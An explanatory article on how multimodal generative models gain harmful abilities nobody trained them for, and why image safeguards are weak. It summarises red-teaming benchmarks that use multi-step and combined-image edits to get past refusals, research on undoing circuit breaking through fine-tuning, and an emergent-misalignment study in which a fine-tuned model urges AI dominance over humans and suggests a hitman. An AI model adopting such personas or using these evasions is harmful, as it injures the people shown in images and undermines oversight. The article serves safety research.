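# Multimodal general-purpose generative models and the harms they cause without being trained for them

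## What is a multimodal general-purpose generative model?

A multimodal general-purpose generative model is a machine-learning model that can produce new content, handle more than one kind of content (text, images, sound or video) and do many different tasks. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are products that run on such models. Someone with a stained ceiling can photograph it, ask ChatGPT what might have caused the stain, get help with a letter to the landlord, and have it edit the photograph so that the ceiling looks freshly painted. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did not build separate tools for diagnosing ceiling stains or writing to landlords.

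A spam filter, by contrast, takes in an email and returns one number, the probability that the email is junk. It can go wrong in two ways, by letting junk through or by hiding a message that the user wanted. Its maker can run it on old emails, count both errors and roughly estimate the damage before release. It cannot do other tasks, such as giving medical advice. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It says that task-specific AI brings measurable benefits where the task is well defined and the data exist, while general-purpose systems offer flexibility and raise different governance problems. A spam filter does harm by failing at its one task, whereas ChatGPT can do harm in a task that OpenAI neither trained it for nor had in mind.

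### How the models produce text and pictures

The model is built on a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, with an adjustable number (a weight, or parameter) on each connection between them. To train it, developers feed in examples, measure the error in the output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The network learns what a cat or a contract looks like from the examples, without anyone writing rules for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces and objects.

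Text models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the kettle is on the", the word "stove" gets a high probability and "treaty" almost none. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 runs. In training, the network predicts each next token in text that people have already written, so the correct token is known. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty.

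That penalty does not measure whether a text is true or safe. A network still has to learn a good deal about the world to score well, because predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook takes more than grammar. But the United Nations panel notes that fluent text remains easier to produce than factual text, and that users often take confident wording as a sign of reliability.

Most image generators use diffusion. During training, developers take a picture with a caption, mix in a known amount of random noise, and train the network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They do this at every noise level, from light grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the software starts from static and a user's caption, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. The result fits the caption and generally resembles the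 training pictures, though it need not copy any of them.

The other method treats a picture as a kind of text. A separate network compresses the image into a grid of codes from a fixed list, and the main model predicts these codes one after another, just as it predicts words. A decoder then turns the grid back into pixels. Because words and pictures can share a single sequence, this method can be used to build a unified multimodal model, which is one model or system that both understands and generates text and images. Some designs combine the two methods, using a language model to plan the picture and a diffusion network to render it.

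To answer a question about a photograph, the system uses a network to convert patches of the photograph into a form that the text model can process alongside the question. To edit a photograph, the image generator takes the photograph and the user's instruction and produces a new picture that keeps most of the old one. It follows the same procedure whether the instruction is to change a ceiling or a person's clothes.

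### From training run to product

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict or reconstruct enormous amounts of text, images or audio, much of it from the internet. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever input it receives. This is not yet very useful. If the input is a question, for example, the model may well produce more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

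Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Post-training also teaches the model to decline some requests. Developers therefore specify how the model should behave mostly at this stage, when it already has a broad base of abilities. However, Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so the division between the stages is less clear than it was.

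A model is only one part of a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model that processes text, images and audio, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. A system may also have filters that block certain inputs or outputs. The distinction matters for harm because one model can be used in many systems. A software firm can rent access to another company's model and build a customer-service chatbot on it, with its own instructions and either its own filters or none.

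In EU law, the provider is the firm that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or service, such as a bank that runs a chatbot for its customers. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and they cannot recall a model once they have released it this way. While the EU was still settling its AI rules, Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert warned in *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, that the shortcomings of one model could spread to thousands of downstream products.

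### The legal definition

Article 3(63) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how its provider places it on the market, and can be integrated into many different systems or applications. Such models are typically trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

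The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give an indicative criterion for whether a model's range is wide enough to count as general-purpose. The criterion has two parts. First, training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. This is about what it takes to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. Second, the model can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

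The Commission puts language first because no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually do less, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures. It also concedes that computing power is "an imperfect proxy" for generality, so what a model can actually do overrides the compute figure. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while a smaller model counts if it turns out to be widely capable. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

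The test therefore concerns a model's breadth rather than its danger. The Commission's examples of models out of scope include one that fills in damaged or missing parts of images, again at 10^24 FLOP. Yet when a user asks a chatbot to alter a photograph of a neighbour, much of what it does is fill in part of the image. The Act comes closer to testing for danger above 10^25 FLOP, where it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", a term it reserves for the most advanced models with a significant impact on the EU market. Providers of these models have further duties to assess and reduce that risk.

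### Why a list of uses says so little

Product safety law usually starts from what a product is for, and the AI Act defines two terms for this. The intended purpose of an AI system is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, promotional material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems. Both terms are easy to apply to the spam filter, because its purpose can be stated in one sentence and it has few foreseeable misuses (perhaps an employer using it to screen staff email for complaints).

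The intended purpose of a product like ChatGPT is hard to define usefully. If the provider writes "an assistant for everyday tasks", almost no use falls outside the purpose, and testers get no guidance on where to look for problems. If the provider writes something narrow, such as drafting and summarising text, a large part of ordinary use counts as misuse. This could include many conversations about health or wellness, which make up one in four chatbot conversations according to a report cited by the United Nations panel.

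When the Commission wrote its guidelines, it found that a precise list of the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose was "not feasible" because there are so many. It instead used the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model. The Commission was classifying models rather than assessing their safety, but a provider who tries to test every use faces the same problem.

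In practice, providers publish a different list, of the uses they forbid. This helps users and engineers know where the limits are, but it covers only the uses somebody thought of. It also has no effect on the output until safeguards implement it. Safeguards are any measures meant to prevent harmful output, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse requests, setting account rules and marking synthetic content. Much therefore depends on what is "reasonably foreseeable". A provider that offers to edit any photograph on any instruction can foresee that some users will upload pictures of classmates and ask for nudity, but it cannot list every wording, language and photograph they might use. How much the law requires providers to foresee depends on liability rules as well as the AI Act.

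### Kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that starts from a user's bad intent. Examples include scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or intimate pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The sexualised pictures that Grok users made from photographs of real people in the winter of 2025–26 belong at least partly in this category. Forgers could retouch photographs long before these models existed, so the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

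A malfunction occurs when the user means no harm but the system gets something wrong, for instance when a chatbot invents a fact or gives misleading advice. Systemic harm comes from widespread use across society, and may involve neither malicious intent nor error. Bengio and colleagues find no effect of AI on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They use "systemic risk" for harms of this kind, while the EU's AI Act applies the term to particular models above a threshold, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses it for risks from very large online platforms and search engines.

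The scheme is useful, but real cases do not always fit it neatly. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, looks like a malfunction to anyone it misleads. But it can also follow directly from training a model on what people like to hear, in which case the training did what it was set up to do.

Some harm also occurs when the product works as designed. Training the model used electricity in a data centre, and so does producing every answer and picture. The edited photograph of the ceiling is accurate, harmless and what the user wanted, but making it still used energy. This could be classed as systemic harm because it becomes large only through mass use, but each use adds to it whether or not the technology changes society in any other way.

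Bengio and colleagues covered environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright in their 2025 edition but left them out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. The omission is not a judgment of how serious those harms are. Maham and Küspert had used nearly the same three categories as Bengio and colleagues (unreliability, misuse and systemic risks) and placed discrimination and privacy violations under unreliability. The United Nations panel lists the environment among the areas where AI may do damage.

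### How many people use them

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure counts monthly users and is up by 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures shouldn't be added together, because they cover different periods and many people use both products.

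User counts can also overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its own research that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can lead to double counting. The order of magnitude is probably still right, because the United Nations panel had already put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion in July. None of these totals shows how many people generate or edit pictures.

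With this many users, even rare events can affect many people. If one in 100,000 of OpenAI's weekly users came to serious harm in a given week (a rate invented for illustration), that would be 12,000 people.

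## How do models learn harmful abilities nobody trained them for?

In pretraining, anything a network learns that improves its predictions lowers its penalty, whether or not the developer wants the finished product to use it. A network that has learned how fraud works can better predict the text of crime novels, and one that has learned common security holes can better predict old computer code. Developers choose the data and the penalty but not the individual abilities, which they often discover only by testing the finished model.

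A model can learn a harmful ability from harmful training data, such as images of abuse or instructions for an attack. It can also gain one by combining things it learned separately from harmless data. Developers can search for harmful data and remove it, but harmful combinations are harder to prevent because the knowledge involved also makes the model useful.

### A forged identity card

Suppose a developer trains an image generator on captioned pictures from the web, none of which shows a forged document. The generator learns from portraits how a face looks in flat, even light, and from scanned letters what signatures look like. It learns from forms and certificates how official documents arrange a photograph, labelled fields and a patterned background. It also learns how light falls on plastic from pictures people post of their library cards.

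The captions link words to each of these features, and a user can combine those words in new ways. A request for an official-looking card with a certain face on the left and a signature at the bottom goes through the same denoising steps as a request for a birthday card. Because the generator follows plain-language instructions, the user doesn't need to know how to retouch a photograph. The picture would fail a check of the card's chip or hologram, but it might fool a business that accepts emailed photos of cards.

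The developer has no forgery dataset to delete. Removing the portraits would ruin the generator for ordinary illustration, and removing the document layouts would make it worse at posters and forms. The developer also cannot inspect every combination in advance, because a model that has learned only 1,000 concepts can combine them in about 166 million different sets of three.

### Experiments on combining concepts

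The stock example in research on image models is a chair in the shape of an avocado, which a model can draw after learning about avocados and chairs separately. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a way to make such combinations explicit. At each denoising step, the same diffusion model estimates the noise once without a caption and once for each description, and the method then adds up the differences:

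combined estimate = e₀ + w₁(e₁ − e₀) + w₂(e₂ − e₀)

Here e₀ is the estimate without a caption, e₁ and e₂ are the estimates for the two descriptions, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each description affects the picture. Subtracting a term instead of adding it steers the picture away from that description. Without further training, the method produced complex combinations absent from the training data. It failed when the underlying model had learned one of the concepts poorly, such as "person", and it had little success combining models trained on different datasets.

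With web data it is hard to be sure that a combination is new, since a picture of an avocado chair may already be online. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) avoids this problem by using a synthetic task. The model receives a short code that states which concepts a picture contains (say, a shape, a colour and a size), so the experimenters know which combinations they have held back from training. The paper finds that success at a combination depends on the product of the success rates for its parts. If a model gets each of three parts right half the time, it gets all three right only about 13% of the time. If it gets each part right 90% of the time, the figure is 73%. A harmful combination could therefore be almost absent in one version of a model and common in the next, even though the developer has only made the model somewhat better at ordinary things.

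Models' ability to recombine concepts has limits. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generates images from the intermediate layers of the text encoder, the network that turns a caption into numbers for the image generator. More complex captions needed more layers before the image matched, which suggests that the encoder assembles a combination gradually. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares several ways of merging two ideas into one object without extra training, and reports biases and constraints in the results. All these experiments used harmless concepts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the concepts are, so there is little reason to expect harmful combinations to be harder.

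### Abusive images in LAION-5B

By 2023 some image generators could produce sexual images of children. Researchers had generally believed that the models did this by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children, according to The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, David Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for a more direct source by searching the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION-5B contained more than five billion links to captioned images on the public web, and developers had trained the popular Stable Diffusion generators on parts of it.

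Thiel compared digital fingerprints (hashes) of the images with those of known abuse material. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of a file, while a perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA can still match a resized picture. To find abuse material that had not already been identified, he also used classifiers and searched for images that closely resembled the known ones, and outside parties verified new candidates. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

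That is roughly one suspected instance per 1.8 million entries. The true number was probably higher, because hash lists cover only images that someone has already reported. The count does not measure how much these images added to the generators' abilities. A model trained on both pornography and family photographs might have produced abusive images without any in its training data. The study shows that the generators were directly exposed to abusive images, but the older explanation could still be a second cause.

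LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. It pointed out that its datasets contained only links and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release, though the filters had evidently missed some. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group also wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete or clean it, and reputable platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download.

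On August 30, 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset, after working with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The cleaning removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. At about the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Neither step affected copies people had already downloaded, and cleaning a dataset does not change a model that has already been trained.

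### What filtering achieves

Nobody needs abuse images in a training set, so the only difficulty is finding them all. Much other risky material also has good uses. A paper on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, so a developer who removes it may lose something useful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering out such texts works and what is lost by doing so.

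They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, they first ran a keyword search that flagged any document with two or more terms from a list on dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

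To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among four options, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no visible loss in general knowledge or common sense scores.

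The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences added in post-training usually failed within a few hundred. This is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much for a capable attacker. Getting good data may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

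Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. The filtered models did well when a question came with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The team also taught models false biology, but this did not help and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the fake texts made them more familiar with the subject.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried filtering on a much larger model in 2026 and got a weaker result. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a much more heavily post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributed this to security material in the general mid-training data (mid-training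 is a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

Maier's conclusion that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose is fair, but a model that practises security tasks has had some direct training in hacking. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cuts lowered the score on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only a sixth of the improvement since K3.

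### Why the two results differ

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start, so their models had no chance to learn the material. Moonshot filtered the data for later stages of training, in a model built on K3, which could already exploit a third of the flaws in the test.

The abilities also differ in what a model has to learn. Which mutations help a certain virus spread is a precise fact that few documents contain. Exploiting a software flaw takes skills that ordinary programming teaches: reading code, following how a program uses memory, and trying things until one works. This makes hacking closer to the identity card than to the abuse images. Moonshot kept the general coding data because it wanted a good coding model, and much of the hacking ability seems to have come from that data.

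The tests also differed. The biology questions mostly required the models to recall facts, whereas Moonshot's test, Maier explains, gave the model the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. That resembles the trial in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract, where filtering also failed.

No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. The models also differ in size by a factor of about 400, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't test models that follow instructions or handle pictures. I think the kind of ability is probably the main factor, because O'Brien and colleagues found a similar split in other teams' experiments, where filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer and sometimes made them easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise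 knowledge from a small set of documents but fails for broad tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

### Suppressing an ability without removing it

In post-training, developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This rewards the model for refusing, whether or not it still has the knowledge to comply. The smallest change in the weights that produces a refusal will usually leave that knowledge intact. Erasing the knowledge could also make the model worse at harmless tasks that depend on it.

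O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them. Experiments by O'Brien's group support this. They tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. At first it worked about as well as filtering. Then they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no biology and no hostile intent, and the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same fine-tuning.

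Suppression is still useful. Circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do, and the two methods together resisted more attacks than either alone. None of the defenses tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A provider that keeps its weights private can also stop users from retraining the model freely, but anyone with the data and some computing power can try to remove the suppression from an open-weight model.

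### Emergent misalignment

If post-training mostly changes which abilities a model shows, it can also bring out bad ones by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security hole that the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful answers that had nothing to do with code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

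The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Three comparisons help to explain the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply with them but did not broadly change its character. The same insecure code had little effect when the user in the training examples openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. In the original examples, an assistant quietly sabotages someone who came for help. The internet text used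 to train models contains many characters like that, and the fine-tuning seems to make the model act like one. Later work at OpenAI, which Betley and colleagues review, found a "toxic persona" feature inside the network that training on insecure code strengthens, which supports this explanation.

Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the network's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20% and 25%. Base models also show the effect, so safety training cannot be its only cause.

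The effect is stronger when a question resembles the training examples in format, for instance when the user asks for the answer as computer code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect's strength varied widely between questions. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which fits the idea that the narrow training brings out something already present in the model.

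It is not clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic. When researchers used mistaken answers written by people, the models became misaligned but also tended to become incoherent. In one set of experiments, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure for the models to become misaligned, and a little further training on good examples undid much of the harm. Betley and colleagues also caution that their questions may not predict the damage a model would do in practice.

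However, companies routinely fine-tune models for narrow jobs, and the usual checks could miss the problem. A test of the job itself would show that the model does what it was trained to do. The model might also pass a test of refusals, because the models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests.

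## Why are models that produce images harder to make safe?

Post-training can make "I can't help with that" a language model's most likely reply to a harmful request, and the model then produces that refusal the same way it produces any other text. An image generator has no equivalent, because denoising turns noise into a picture whatever the prompt is. A refusal therefore has to come from a language model that reads the request first, or from a filter around the generator.

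The same model can refuse harmful requests for text more often than harmful requests for pictures. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* that Show-o2, an open-weight unified model, refused 52% of harmful requests for text but none of those for pictures. Janus-Pro, another such model, refused 40% of the text requests and none of the picture requests. Commercial systems do refuse requests for pictures, but Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *UniSAFE* that with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 these refusals always came from the surrounding system, which returned an error message or nothing. GPT-5 mostly declined harmful text requests in its own words.

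### Harmless parts, harmful picture

The system around the model first has to recognise a harmful request, which is harder when the request is spread over words and pictures. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a teacher at a school fair and another of a bar table covered in empty glasses, and asks the model to seat her at the table. The photographs and the instruction are each unobjectionable, but the resulting image is false evidence that she was drinking, and she could lose her job over it.

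The parts of the forged identity card came from the training data, but in the teacher example the user supplies them, including the teacher's face, which may not have been in that data. A generator that works only from text can draw celebrities because it was trained on many captioned pictures of them. It can't draw a private person who wasn't in its training data, but this accidental protection disappears when users can upload a picture to edit.

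Providers work hard to preserve likeness in edited images because customers want it. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a business customer praises edits that don't lose "the character, composition or visual identity of the original image". When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in 2025, its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* listed the ability to transform uploaded pictures among the new capabilities and warned that these capabilities brought new risks.

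Whether the picture does harm also depends on facts outside it, such as whether the teacher agreed to it. She might have asked for it as a joke for her retirement party. The pixels would be the same, so a filter that checks only the picture can't detect her consent.

A user can also reach a harmful picture gradually. Four edits, each changing only a posture or an expression, could turn a photograph of two colleagues talking into apparent evidence of an assault. A filter that compares each request with the latest picture detects only a small change each time. To catch the harm, the system has to track the whole conversation or judge the finished picture independently of the earlier edits.

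### UniSAFE

Lee and colleagues designed UniSAFE, published in March 2026, to measure how much a model's safety depends on how the picture is produced. For each type of harm, they started with 20 short descriptions of what makes an output unacceptable, such as a forged diploma. Gemini 2.5 Pro then placed each of these in an ordinary-looking scene. Human experts removed the poor ones, leaving 781 target pictures.

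For each target, the team prepared four test cases:

- a written description of the picture
- one starting image and an instruction to edit it
- two images and an instruction to combine them
- a series of four requests that builds up the picture step by step

In the editing and combination cases, each part was meant to look harmless on its own. Another 1,226 targets involved harmful text, and each had three cases: a written request, the same request typed into an image, and a request combining an image with a question. In total, there were 6,802 cases across seven task types. The team ran them on two commercial and 13 open models, skipping any tasks a model did not support. The table shows the share of cases in which the commercial systems produced unsafe output.

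| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Image editing | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Image combination | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Multi-turn editing | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text to text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Image to text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Image and text to text | 12.7% | 36.0% |

The way a user requests an image affects how often a model produces the target image, but the riskiest method differs between systems. GPT-5 produced the target image 8.4 percentage points more often when combining two images than when given a written description. With 781 cases per task, that difference is probably real, but the 2.6-point difference between text-to-image and editing could easily be chance. Gemini was least safe at editing and multi-turn editing, while combining two images was no riskier than a written description.

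The gap between pictures and text is larger, at least for GPT-5, which produced unsafe output in about 30% of the image cases and 8% of the text cases. However, this comparison is less well controlled because the four image tasks shared one set of targets and the three text tasks shared another. The text targets include hacking and economic harm, which have no counterpart among the image targets. For Gemini, the team also had to use different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

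The judges may also have widened the gap. Lee and colleagues had three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) rate every output, then averaged the ratings. The judges often differed on how much was unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in effect rating its own output, rated 23% of Gemini's text-to-text answers unsafe, while GPT-5 nano rated 52% of them unsafe.

Three people rated a sample of the outputs on the same scale as the AI judges, from 0 for a refusal to 3 for high risk, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the AI average. Lee and colleagues calculated this from 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, so it shows that the AI judges rank models and tasks much as people do, but not that they agree with people about individual pictures.

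The human ratings also show a smaller gap between pictures and text than the AI judges' ratings do. Averaged over the tasks, people gave Gemini's pictures 1.65 and its text 1.56, whereas the AI judges gave them 1.60 and 1.27. People gave GPT-5's pictures 1.10 and its text 0.76, so its gap is still present in the human ratings. The human ratings show no gap for Alibaba's open Qwen models.

The open models never refused anything, yet they produced unsafe output in only 28% of the image-combination cases they could attempt, compared with 39% for the commercial systems. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often misunderstood the instruction and drew something irrelevant. If so, they will become less safe as they improve. In text-to-text tasks, Show-o2 produced unsafe output 54% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, Show-o, but the two also start from different language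 models, which may explain part of the difference. The paper also reports correlations between ability and unsafe output, but these are weak evidence because they are based on only four models.

### What the safety checks respond to

An image-editing system can use both the instruction and the photograph to decide whether to refuse a request. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much each one affects that decision. They paired 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the image quality, three asked the system to hide sensitive content, and three asked for something harmful. Because every picture got the same instructions, any difference in refusals between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

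Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 82%. When the instruction was neutral but the picture was unsafe, they refused 24% and 22%. When the instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the picture was safe. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe pictures and 12.7% on unsafe ones. OpenAI's model refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, even though a moderation tool scored the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that single words triggered the refusals.

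The researchers count it as a failure when a system makes a neutral edit to an unsafe picture, but they concede that this is debatable. A newspaper, for example, may have good reason to brighten a war photograph. The systems also refused about 20% of requests to hide the sensitive part of an unsafe picture, which is harder to defend.

Checking only the finished picture is not enough to catch harmful edits. When Peng and colleagues compared their AI judge with human annotators, the two agreed on 93% of edited pictures if the judge was told what the user had wanted, but on only 80% if it was given just the picture. The annotators also agreed with each other less about edited pictures than about other outputs, because many edits are small and their purpose is hard to guess from the result. A reliable check therefore needs the original photograph, the instruction and the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT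 Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes analyzing input images and prompts together to address malicious edits.

Some kinds of harm are easier to recognise than others. In Yang and colleagues' sexual category, Gemini allowed 65% of edits to safe pictures and 24% of edits to unsafe ones, and the systems' decisions depended on the picture more in this category than in any other. Lee and colleagues also found models fairly robust against sexual content but weak on violence. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people rated 1,500 images that models had produced from harmful rewrites of news captions, and found harmful content in 89% of the images for gore and 48% of those for sexual content. Developers have worked on detecting nudity for years, and it is visible in the image, whereas a forged receipt may look exactly like a real one.

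### Does merging the two abilities weaken refusals?

Many unified models start out as language models that already refuse harmful requests. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, Uni-SafeBench (April 2026), to test whether these models still refuse after developers train them to produce images. It contains 2,939 harmful requests in seven tasks. The most useful comparison covers the 630 requests for harmful text, because both the original language model and the unified models built on it can attempt them.

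Peng and colleagues counted a response as safe if it was acceptable both on its own and in light of the request. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely 98.1% of the time. For three unified models built on it, the rates were 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel.

Qwen2.5 put 94% of its probability for the first token of its answer on refusal words, compared with 17% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. The requests contained only text, so difficulty in understanding pictures can't explain the drop.

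The comparison does not show that merging the two abilities is the cause. Turning Qwen2.5 into Bagel changed the architecture, the training objective and the data at once, and any of these could have weakened the refusals. For instance, fine-tuning on harmless text was enough to undo circuit breaking. The 38-point gap between Show-o2 and Bagel also suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

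Peng and colleagues also compare Janus-Pro, at 63.5% safe, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, at 97.8%, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because Janus-Pro was built from a base model without safety training. The version of DeepSeek-VL that also lacks safety training scored 64.8%. By that comparison, learning to generate images lowered Janus-Pro's score by only 1.3 percentage points.

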